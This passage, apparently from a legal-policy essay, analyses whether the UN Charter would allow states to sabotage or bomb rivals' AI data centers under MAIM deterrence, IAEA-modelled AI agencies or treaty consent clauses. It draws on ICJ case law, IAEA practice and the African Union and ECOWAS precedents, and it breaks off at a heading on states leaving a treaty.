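Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original paper leaves unclear whether MAIM is a claim about how states will behave or about how they should. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, treats MAIM as both a diagnosis and a prescription in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defended the original paper but conceded that it could have been clearer.

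As a prediction, MAIM needs no legal basis, just as a criminologist needs none to forecast burglaries. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader in AI and China as the rival:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (he puts this at about 70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
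- If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25% chance that events follow this course. In this estimate, Delaney treats law only as a possible influence on governments. He gives as one reason to doubt that China would physically strike a rival's civilian AI projects that such strikes are far outside current norms, although he considers cyberattacks already normal.

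MAIM is also policy advice. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy page for the strategy quotes an endorser as saying that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". The commenter who defended the paper summarized its normative claim as keeping AI projects vulnerable to one another, for example by concentrating computing power in a few places and not fortifying it. This part of the advice raises no problem under the Charter, because a government is free to leave its own data centers exposed.

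But the same commenter suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage a project for trying to build a large underground data center. That would mean threatening another state for protecting its own property, possibly long before any dangerous training run. Such a threat would need a legal basis, and neither the commenter nor the paper offered one.

### Could a state prove that it had to act?

A government that followed the advice and claimed self-defense would have to prove, among other things, that force was necessary. Several strategic criticisms of MAIM are also reasons to doubt that the government could prove necessity.

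Evidence is one difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China cannot monitor each other's AI work well, so either could miss a real breakthrough or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. The second error is more serious for a legal defense. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ required the United States to prove the attacks it said it was answering, and found its evidence insufficient. Those attacks had already happened and left physical damage, whereas State A would need to prove what an unfinished model would be able to do.

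A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would also have to explain why it acted when it did. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a project crosses the line. Once a project does cross it, rivals may have very little time to respond. The essay suggests earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centers.

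Moving the line to a certain number of chips would let State A show quite convincingly that State B had crossed it. But it would also weaken State A's case for using force, because chips in a building are much further from harming anyone than an AI that is already designing its successor, and State A would have more time for sanctions and negotiation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They note that American generals have left it unclear which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Unclear red lines may be enough for deterrence, but they would be little help to a government that had already attacked and had to explain to the Security Council exactly what it was defending itself against.

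Sabotage may also achieve too little. The MIRI essay reports that in the tabletop exercises its author had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. A strike that only delays development could still be necessary if the delay allowed for something else, such as inspections. It would be harder to defend as one of a series of attacks with no expected end.

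There may also be alternatives to force. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience as a way to deter conflict over advanced AI. If State A could protect itself in these ways, it could not claim that only an airstrike would work. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that resilience cannot protect a country from a rival with a strategic monopoly. If they are right about what ASI can do, this is a strong answer on necessity, but State A would still have no armed attack to respond to.

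### Whether the law would follow

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people now regard building ASI as a grave escalation. They expect this to change because "geopolitical norms adapt to strategic realities", and note that MAD would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. Once national security experts understand the danger, they argue, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to domestic and foreign audiences. The change would have to be large. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI training is now a normal, legitimate activity, while firing missiles at data centers is considered unacceptable. MAIM, they say, would require governments to see large training runs or data centers as acts of war.

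MAD is a poor precedent for changing the law. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the strategy never depended on a new right to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe MAD as retaliation and MAIM as preemption. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which is a closer parallel. But whether other governments accepted that the United States had a right to attack matters more legally than its willingness to do so.

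Customary law changes when states generally adopt a new practice because they believe the law permits or requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. In its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the ICJ found that a new rule can form fairly quickly, but that the practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests are specially affected. One state's claim to a new right therefore does not change the law by itself, though the ICJ reasoned in *Nicaragua* that such a claim might help to do so if other states shared it in principle.

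How a government defends a strike also affects whether the strike could help change the law. The United States had sometimes justified intervening in other countries by citing their ideology or level of armaments, and in *Nicaragua* the ICJ treated these justifications as statements of policy rather than claims about the law. If a government bombed a data center and said only that it had to preserve the balance of power, that would probably count as a statement of policy too. If it instead claimed self-defense against an armed attack, it would be appealing to the existing rule, which on the Court's reasoning tends to confirm that rule even if the claim is wrong. Governments could still stretch the meaning of "armed attack" over time, but only if others accepted the wider reading.

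Covert sabotage is especially unlikely to produce new law, because other governments cannot accept or reject a legal claim that nobody has made. The lower rungs of the ladder, which states are most likely to use, would therefore do the least to make maiming lawful. But Hendrycks and Khoja count it as an advantage that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack.

The countries with the most advanced AI projects would also have to agree, and they have good reasons not to. In 1945, the United States claimed the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. Other coastal states soon made similar claims, which did the United States little harm, and the practice became law within about two decades. A right to destroy dangerous data centers would be much less attractive to the United States if other countries copied it. If it asserted the right against China, China could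 do the same in return, and many of the largest targets are in the United States.

The Charter is a further obstacle, because amending it takes the consent of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Its parties could also come to agree on a broader reading of Article 51 through their practice. But most lawyers regard at least the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which only another peremptory norm can replace, so agreement between a few AI powers would not be enough.

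Even if all this happened, it might come too late for the first attacker, because a court judges conduct by the law in force at the time. For the new rule to make the first strike lawful, governments would have to accept it beforehand, by saying clearly what kind of AI project justifies force and who may use it. That would probably involve the lengthy negotiations that MAIM is supposed to do without.

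## Proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that deterrence would make long treaty negotiations unnecessary. Other proposals call for an international agency to inspect AI projects, even though creating one would require such negotiations. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would sometimes catch a government breaking the rules or turning inspectors away, and someone would then have to decide whether to use force. Most proposals do not specify who would make that decision.

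### What the proposals provide for a violator

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an early and prominent proposal published as a short OpenAI post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The post does not discuss a country that refuses inspection or mention force.

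OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argues that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, so its proposed agency would supervise the most powerful projects without banning them. A strike fits poorly into such a scheme, because few governments would bomb a company for skipping an audit.

The following month António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he was "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he admired the IAEA's expertise and said it had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such an agency. His answers on the subject did not cover violations, enforcement or the use of force.

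Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued for an International AI Agency in 2021. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) saw "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA. UN members had recently adopted the Global Digital Compact, which asked for proposals for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI but did not mention an agency. The essay does not specify what an agency should do if a state refuses inspection, and it does not discuss force against AI facilities.

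Plans to control a technology by force predate AI. In 1944, American international lawyers discussed an international air force that could act immediately against an aggressor. The UN's founders settled for national troops that members were supposed to make available to the Security Council. Hopes for international control of nuclear weapons also failed. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed the more modest bargain behind the IAEA, in which countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up seeking the bomb. The IAEA, which people now want to copy for AI, therefore replaced more ambitious schemes.

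*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) goes further than the other proposals by drafting a treaty. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit MIRI later chose. Article II would require parties to investigate credible threats and to report to the Security Council any "individual or group" suspected of developing highly dangerous AI.

The draft is much vaguer about inspection. The parties would recognize the need for independent evaluators to conduct investigations on their territory and promise to negotiate a protocol in good faith. Until they agreed on one, a party that kept evaluators out would probably not be in breach. The agency would also depend on further negotiations. Its main purpose would be to ensure that parties enforced the treaty effectively, but the draft lists no powers for doing so.

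The draft has no clause on the use of force. A government seeking permission to strike might cite Article IV, which requires each party to develop and test plans to halt dangerous AI development swiftly. But Miotti's two examples, stopping a training run and withdrawing online access to a model, are things a state can do to companies under its own control. Article XII also commits the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The draft has no clause on states that never join, although it would take effect after only two ratifications.

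*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a United Nations advisory body, considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. It said governments might eventually need an institution with "monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement powers" if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of uncontrollable AI and signs of emerging superintelligence. The report does not explain what "enforcement" would involve, and its discussion of the agency does not mention force. The possible functions it lists include investigating incidents, reporting serious breaches, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses.

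The members credited the IAEA's influence partly to "the threat of Security Council action", but they also described enforcement that doesn't require the Council. Countries uphold international aviation standards by restricting market access, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, relies on the damage that noncompliance does to a country's reputation. If methods like these worked for AI, State A would find it harder to argue that it had no alternative to an airstrike.

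### How the IAEA deals with noncompliance

IAEA inspectors work under safeguards agreements, in which a government declares its nuclear material and lets the agency check the declarations. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the government to correct it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the government still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance (VCDNP 2023).

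Losing assistance is a serious penalty only for a government that needs it. An AI agency could offer computing power or technical support and threaten to withdraw it, but a country able to build a frontier data center would probably need that help least.

The IAEA cannot use force or authorize anyone else to use it. Its Statute includes guards among the agency's staff and makes the agency responsible for protecting nuclear material in its own stores from sabotage and "forcible seizure", but provides no force to send against a government. Article III requires the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence.

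The Board has a good deal of discretion in practice, although the Statute makes the sequence look automatic. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, counts eight significant cases, starting with Iraq in 1991. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", which presumably meant it wanted no action. The Arms Control Association points out that the Statute does not define noncompliance and leaves the finding to the Board, which is a political body.

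Governments can dispute even the wording of an inspection report. In 2003 the United States pressed IAEA staff to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance", hoping to trigger a referral to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and did not want that finding yet. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei received legal advice that he had discretion, and he wrote of "breaches" instead. Findlay reports that the Board followed his wording and used "non-compliance" only in a later resolution. Governments might likewise argue over whether to call State B's conduct non-compliance, even if an AI agency's inspectors agreed on every fact about its data center.

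No member of the Board has a veto, which is a clear advantage over the Security Council. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. On September 9, 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). This was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral but could not block it, although either could veto enforcement measures in the Council. By contrast, under MIRI's November draft, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

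The IAEA's Board of Governors can also find a state noncompliant without proof that it is building a bomb. The draft of the Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran, quoted by PBS, treats years of failure to cooperate over undeclared material as noncompliance. The draft adds that the agency's inability to give assurance that the program was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. An AI agency with similar rules could report a state to the Council for shutting out inspectors, without establishing what the state was training. That report would not entitle another state to attack.

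### Who has to admit inspectors

A government has to admit IAEA inspectors only if it has agreed to. Under its Statute, the agency applies safeguards to a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, or to an arrangement between states at the request of the parties. It must respect "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and its agreements with them. A country can join the agency without opening its whole nuclear program to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan are members, but they have accepted safeguards only at particular facilities.

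The wider duty comes from Article III of the NPT, which requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). If State B had not joined the equivalent treaty on AI, it could turn inspectors away without breaking any rule. The agency could not require State B to admit them, but the Security Council could, because its Chapter VII decisions bind all UN members.

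The NPT's duty to accept inspections also does not cover the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, which are the permanent members of the Security Council. They have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspection. An AI agency could not copy this arrangement, because the United States and China lead in AI and the projects that most need inspecting are likely to be on their territory. Both countries would have to accept a level of inspection that the IAEA has never been able to require of them.

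The United Nations advisory body saw other limits to the comparison. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, and states control much of the infrastructure for making them, whereas private companies in many countries develop AI. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and the advisory body expected weaponized AI to be neither. This objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which still need conspicuous data centers. It may become stronger if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, which is why Miotti's draft provides for yearly reviews of its limits.

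### Consent for inspection and the Council for coercion

These proposals imply two legal bases. Consent, given in a treaty or safeguards agreement, would justify inspection. Coercive measures would need the Security Council's authority, except for sanctions and other peaceful measures that states may take on their own. Miotti's draft explicitly refers suspected developers to the Council. The other proposals borrow from the IAEA, whose procedure also leads to the Council.

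Agreeing to inspections does not imply consenting to an attack. If State B joined an AI agency and later expelled the inspectors, it would violate its agreement, and State A could respond with countermeasures short of force. The expulsion would not be an armed attack, so State A would have only whatever right of self-defense it already had under Article 51. The agency's finding of noncompliance would neither create nor remove that right.

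An agency modelled on the IAEA is easier to reconcile with the UN Charter than MIRI's draft or MAIM, because it needs no new right to use force. But it provides no way to stop a noncompliant state if the Security Council will not act.

### Finding the facts before deciding on force

The best argument for an agency is that it could establish the facts before any government decides to attack. Without one, a state considering a strike would rely on its own intelligence about a facility it had never entered, and other governments would have to trust a country that might gain from crippling a competitor. Inspectors could check how many chips the site contained and whether the company was using them for a forbidden training run. If the suspicions were wrong, the accused state could use the inspection to prove it before any strike.

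Iraq shows both the value and the limits of international inspections. On March 7, 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and the IAEA had no power to delay them. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the program.

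If State B was breaking the rules, a neutral report would help State A persuade other members of the Council. It would also help State A argue that force was necessary in self-defense, since State A could show that it had tried inspection and that State B had obstructed it. The report would be less useful for proving an armed attack. Inspectors can establish that a training run exceeds a limit, but experts might still disagree about whether the resulting model would be catastrophic, because that is a scientific forecast.

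Using force can also end the fact-finding. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, the day after the Board found Iran noncompliant, and the United States joined later that month. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in September that Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants. The Board had asked Iran in June to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. A government that bombed a data center might similarly lose its best way to find out whether the chips or the model had survived.

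### The objection that an agency is too slow

The Iran cases suggest that State A's four months would run out long before the agency finished. Allegations about secret facilities at Natanz and Arak emerged in 2002. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline, which explains that a finding and a referral usually take separate resolutions. In the recent case, the referral came about fifteen months after the June 2025 finding.

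Findlay gives several reasons for the delays. Board members prefer consensus and dislike reporting a fellow member, so they tend to ask for more verification unless the evidence is overwhelming. Some want to give the accused government time to return to compliance, and others would rather keep a case than hand it to an unpredictable Council. Comprehensive safeguards agreements also oblige the Board to give the government "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance.

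Most of these causes of delay are political, and the procedure can move faster. In 1993 the Director General asked for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. Less than two months after the request, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Council. The Statute sets no minimum period between steps and lets the Board meet whenever it chooses. An AI treaty could also set short deadlines, as MIRI's draft does, but these give a government less time to clear up a false alarm.

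The United Nations advisory body also warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, any response may come too late. It recommended continuous scientific assessment in the meantime. An agency could do the equivalent by monitoring large data centers from the time they open. If inspectors were already in State B's facility when the training run began, State A could spend its four months arguing over what to do about the run. The objection would be much harder to answer if the agency first had to negotiate access.

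### Proposals and official talks in 2026

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an agreement centered on a new organization, whose main job would be to specify when developers could safely resume work that the agreement had limited. Finke expects violations to lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under other international agreements. Some proposals would instead give the signatories keys to one another's AI hardware, so any of them could halt a violator by withholding its key. Finke assumes that signatories will not have such keys and that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

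Finke also considers what happens if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. He expects signatories to press such countries to join, but he does not propose attacking their data centers. He recommends letting signatories withdraw on four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead. This avoids using force against a non-party, but withdrawal would restart the competition that the agreement was meant to restrain.

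Official talks have apparently not reached any of these questions. The United States and China agreed to new discussions on AI safety at a Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They had held a first round by late September, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

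On September 25 and 26 the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text refers to AI. The quoted passages do not mention inspections, an international agency, penalties or force.

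The next exchange was due by November 2026. Neither announcement, as quoted, defines "incident", so State A could not be sure that a training run it feared would count as one.

The incident channel could still matter in a legal dispute over a strike. If State A had a direct line to State B's government and never used it to ask for an explanation or a halt, it would struggle to show that bombing the data center was necessary.

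## Whether treaty consent can make a strike lawful

A treaty could require its parties to consent to strikes as well as inspections, but agreeing to inspections alone is not agreeing to an attack. Article XII of MIRI's draft, which lets any party strike on credible evidence of forbidden AI work, comes close to requiring consent to strikes. Suppose a treaty with that wording is in force, State A is a party, and State B's company is still four months from finishing its model. Whether State A can rely on State B's consent depends on whether State B is a party, has left the treaty, or never joined it.

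### What a party agrees to

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Article 20 treats valid consent as a circumstance precluding wrongfulness, meaning a fact that stops an otherwise unlawful act from being unlawful. State B's valid consent would have this effect on State A's strike, but the ban on force would still bind both states and would apply in full to any attack outside the terms of that consent. A state can consent before or during the act. If it approves only afterward, it gives up its claim over the act, but the act was still wrongful when it happened.

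Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, prefer the theory that consent takes an operation outside Article 2(4) from the start, rather than precluding the wrongfulness of a breach. They admit that the difference is small. State A's strike would be lawful toward State B under either theory, provided the consent was valid.

Some parts of Article XII limit the consent, while others only add duties. Foreign troops who stay past the agreed date are outside the host's consent, whereas troops who fail to pay their rent have breached a duty but are still there with consent. Similarly, a strike would probably still be within the consent if State A published its statement about it late. A strike without credible evidence would fall outside the consent and be an unlawful use of force. The wording favors State A in that Article XII requires credible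 evidence, not proof, so State B would have consented to some strikes that turn out to be mistakes.

State B could also deny that it had consented at all. Article XII has no sentence in which each party explicitly agrees to strikes on its own territory, and adding one would settle the point. The article as a whole probably amounts to consent, but because it also invokes self-defense, State B's lawyers could argue that the parties had merely acknowledged a right they already had. State A would bear the burden of showing consent.

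State B's reason for joining might matter too. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the ability to make and hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join, which implies that a country with chips may face such a response if it stays out. But under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained through a threat of force that violates the Charter. A small country that joined after the United States and China threatened its data centers could therefore claim that its ratification was invalid. The claim would succeed only if the threat was unlawful, which depends on whether the two countries had any right to strike a country outside the treaty. Economic sanctions, which the paper also mentions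 as a way to bring countries in, would probably not void the treaty, because the governments that negotiated the Convention left economic coercion out of the rule and condemned it in a separate declaration.

### Consent given years in advance

Many African states have done something like consenting years in advance to the use of force against them, which governments rarely do. A coup in Niger in July 2023 made lawyers ask whether such consent can make force lawful. Niger was a member of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), whose 1999 security protocol allows the bloc to intervene when someone overthrows an elected government. ECOWAS gave the officers who had seized power one week to reinstate the president or face possible military action. They refused and called the threat aggression. ECOWAS never invaded, so the argument that the protocol supplied consent remained untested.

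One dispute is over how specific the consent must be. Buchan and Tsagourias think Niger's general consent was enough, because the protocol names the circumstances that allow intervention and the members agreed to let ECOWAS decide whether those circumstances exist. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger* likewise finds no rule that consent must be definite or close in time to the operation. Article XII is reasonably specific by this standard, since it lists the forbidden activities and the kinds of action parties may take against them.

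Article XII is weaker on who decides. Giorgio Gaja, who prepared the International Law Commission's reports on the responsibility of international organizations, accepted that a state can consent to a specific intervention. But he thought that a general consent allowing another state to intervene militarily "on its own initiative" would conflict with a peremptory norm. In ECOWAS, a council decides by a two-thirds majority. Under the AI draft, State A would judge the evidence and attack by itself, which is very close to what Gaja thought impermissible. The treaty would be easier to defend if it required the Executive Council to approve a strike first.

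Treaties that let one state act alone have a poor record. Turkey cited a 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's constitutional order when it invaded the island in 1974. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still in the north. In 2019 Turkey cited a 1998 agreement with Syria to help justify an offensive there. According to Just Security, that agreement allowed security measures up to five kilometers inside Syria. The offensive went much deeper, and the Syrian government condemned it.

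### An objection on the day

The harder question is whether consent given in a treaty still holds if the government objects at the time of the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias think it does, because a treaty binds the state whoever governs it, and a state that no longer consents can withdraw through the treaty's own procedure. They also argue that requiring fresh consent would make the ECOWAS clause useless, because officers who had just taken power in a coup would never invite foreign troops to remove them.

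Just Security accepts advance consent as a legal basis but holds that a state can revoke it at any time, because the right to revoke comes from sovereignty and overrides the ordinary rules on leaving treaties. Others require fresh consent for each operation. Buchan and Tsagourias quote the legal scholar Erika de Wet saying so, and the Institute of International Law, an association of senior international lawyers, took a similar position in a 2011 resolution. Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, describes legal opinion as divided.

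Whether State B had to consent again or could merely revoke its old consent would make little difference to State A. A government that learns of an impending airstrike on its territory will almost certainly object, and the objection would defeat State A's claim of consent under either rule. The difference would matter only if State B stayed silent, perhaps because it had lost control of the site or privately welcomed the strike. If State B objects, State A can rely on the treaty consent only if Buchan and Tsagourias are right.

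Both sides cite the ICJ's 2005 judgment in *Armed Activities* (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda). Congo had allowed Ugandan troops to operate against rebels in its east and later signed a protocol with Uganda on border security. The Court found that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time, without formalities. Just Security treats this as a general right. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that if a state can withdraw informal consent informally, it must withdraw formal consent, such as consent given in a treaty, formally. The judgment is weak support for either side, because the Court traced Congo's consent to an authorization that came before the protocol and so did not have to decide how a state revokes consent given in a treaty.

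The argument from purpose applies at least as strongly to AI as to coups. The drafters wrote Article XII for governments that cheat, and a cheating government could defeat it simply by objecting. Just Security also describes, without endorsing, some limits on revocation that legal writers have suggested. A regime that had just overthrown a democracy might not be able to revoke its predecessor's consent, and a government might forfeit the right to revoke consent by failing to protect its own population from atrocities. These limits would rarely help State A, because State B's government may be freely elected and may sincerely believe that the model will benefit its citizens. State A could reply that a government building ASI endangers its own people, but states have accepted a responsibility to protect populations only from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

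### The African Union's right to intervene

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is the best-known treaty right of this kind. It recognizes the Union's right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, after a decision by the Union's Assembly of heads of state and government. The article does not mention the Security Council. The law blog Afronomicslaw frames the question as whether such an intervention would breach the ban on force if it was neither self-defense nor authorized by the Council.

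The argument that a treaty-authorized strike would be lawful rests on the target state's consent. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that by ratifying the Act, every member empowered the African Union's Assembly to authorize force on its territory. A government that dislikes an intervention when it comes has still consented to it. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the Security Council's power to authorize force also comes from a treaty that states agreed to, and they see no reason why states could not give another organization a similar power.

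The main argument against relying on treaty consent is that Article 53 of the UN Charter requires regional bodies to get the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action. Amvane concludes that the African Union needs this authorization in principle but could act without it in some circumstances. In 2005 the Union stated in its plan for a standby force that it would seek Council authorization for enforcement. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the plan is not legally binding and that an intervention with consent does not need authorization under Article 53, because it involves no prohibited force. The comparison with the Security Council is also imperfect. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties, so a power created by another treaty cannot override them. Niyo thinks this priority may not matter where consent is valid, because there would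 then be no conflict with the Charter.

Scholars also disagree about what Article 4(h) adds to the law. According to *Intervention in Response to Atrocities*, Tiyanjana Maluwa considers it the most consequential recent contribution by African states to international law, while Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis think it means less than many of its supporters believe.

Practice has not settled the question, because the Union has never intervened under Article 4(h) alone. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites de Wet's finding that the Union's military operations have relied on the incumbent government's consent or on UN authorization. The Union came closest to invoking the article alone in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention. Burundi refused, and the next month the Union decided not to intervene.

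Niyo cites Burundi and the Gambia as evidence that states expect fresh consent. In the Gambia in 2017, ECOWAS troops entered only after the newly elected president had asked for help. Buchan and Tsagourias draw no such rule from either case. They note that in Burundi it was unclear whether the situation was grave enough or whether force was the last resort, and that very few states objected on legal grounds. They are right that two cases cannot establish a rule. But State A would want an example of states accepting an intervention that the local government opposed and that only a treaty justified, and the African practice does not provide one.

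Even if Article 4(h) is lawful, it differs from the AI draft in important ways. It requires a collective decision, and it covers acts that were already international crimes before the African Union existed, whereas training a large model is currently legal almost everywhere. The draft's position may be easier in one respect, because Article 53 of the UN Charter applies to regional bodies and a worldwide coalition might not count as one. But the coalition would still have to show consent to avoid breaching Article 2(4) of the Charter.

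### Whether states can agree to this at all

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. Most lawyers think at least the core of the ban on force is such a norm, so critics can argue that Article XII is void because states cannot give up that protection by treaty. The usual reply is that the norm prohibits force *against* a state, which does not include force the state has consented to.

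Buchan and Tsagourias give this reply and also take the minority position that the ban is not peremptory. Corten accepts that consent can take an operation outside the ban, but only if the state consents to that particular operation. Buchan and Tsagourias object that the military action is the same whether the state consented that morning or in an old treaty. This is a fair point if the consent still exists. But if State B's objection revoked it, the strike would be ordinary prohibited force, and a clause that permitted the strike anyway would conflict with the norm. The peremptory norm objection therefore depends largely on whether State B revoked its consent.

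If Article XII conflicted with a peremptory norm when the treaty was concluded, the whole treaty could be void, including its training limits, chip controls and inspections. The Vienna Convention does not allow the parties to remove the offending clause and keep the rest in such a case. Governments that wanted a force clause could reduce this risk by putting it in a separate protocol.

### If State B never joined

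If State B never joined the treaty, State A has no treaty consent to rely on. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party, without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises for a third state only if the parties intend this and the third state "expressly accepts that obligation in writing".

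State B would therefore break no treaty obligation by training above the limit, and it would not have agreed to a strike. It might, for example, promise in a letter to respect the limits in return for access to chips, but refuse to accept any right to attack. State A could then enforce the limits, but only by peaceful means.

*1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article in a later convention that also covers international organizations, describes the rule in Article 34 as a fundamental principle and says drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions. Two possible exceptions are relevant here, but neither would justify a strike. If nearly every country stopped large training runs in the belief that the law required it, the limit could become customary law and bind State B without its signature. Even then, a violation would permit countermeasures,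 which exclude force. The Vienna Convention also leaves room for treaty obligations on an aggressor, but only as a result of measures taken under the Charter in response to its aggression. State A would first have to show that State B had committed aggression.

The danger that the drafters see in ASI cannot substitute for consent that State B has refused to give. It is a good reason to press State B to join the treaty and to take the matter to the Security Council, and it is also a starting point for an argument about self-defense.

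### What the promise about aggression can do

In Article XII, the parties promise each other not to treat a measured strike as aggression or respond to it with sanctions. This promise could help State A. Another party that disapproved of the strike could not lawfully impose sanctions that breached the promise. If State B was a party, it would find it hard to claim compensation for a strike that met the article's conditions.

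But the promise does not help State A if State B's consent has lapsed. While the consent stands, the strike is not an armed attack, so State B has no right of self-defense to give up. If State B has validly revoked its consent, a sufficiently grave strike is an armed attack, and State B can invoke self-defense, which the Charter calls an inherent right. State B would argue that its earlier promise to other governments could not take that right away.

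A promise made in a treaty does not affect the rights of a state that never joined, including its right to defend itself. The treaty's parties also cannot decide for the Security Council what counts as aggression.

Treaty parties with outside allies would face conflicting obligations. Suppose State C has joined the AI treaty but also has a defense pact with State B, which has not. State C has promised State A, another treaty party, not to treat a measured strike as a justification for force, but it has also promised to help State B if B is attacked. Under the Vienna Convention, the pact still governs relations between C and B because B never agreed to the AI treaty. If A struck B, C would have to break one of its promises or find that the strike did not meet the conditions of Article XII. Governments with many allies would need to resolve this conflict before ratifying.

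### If State B has left

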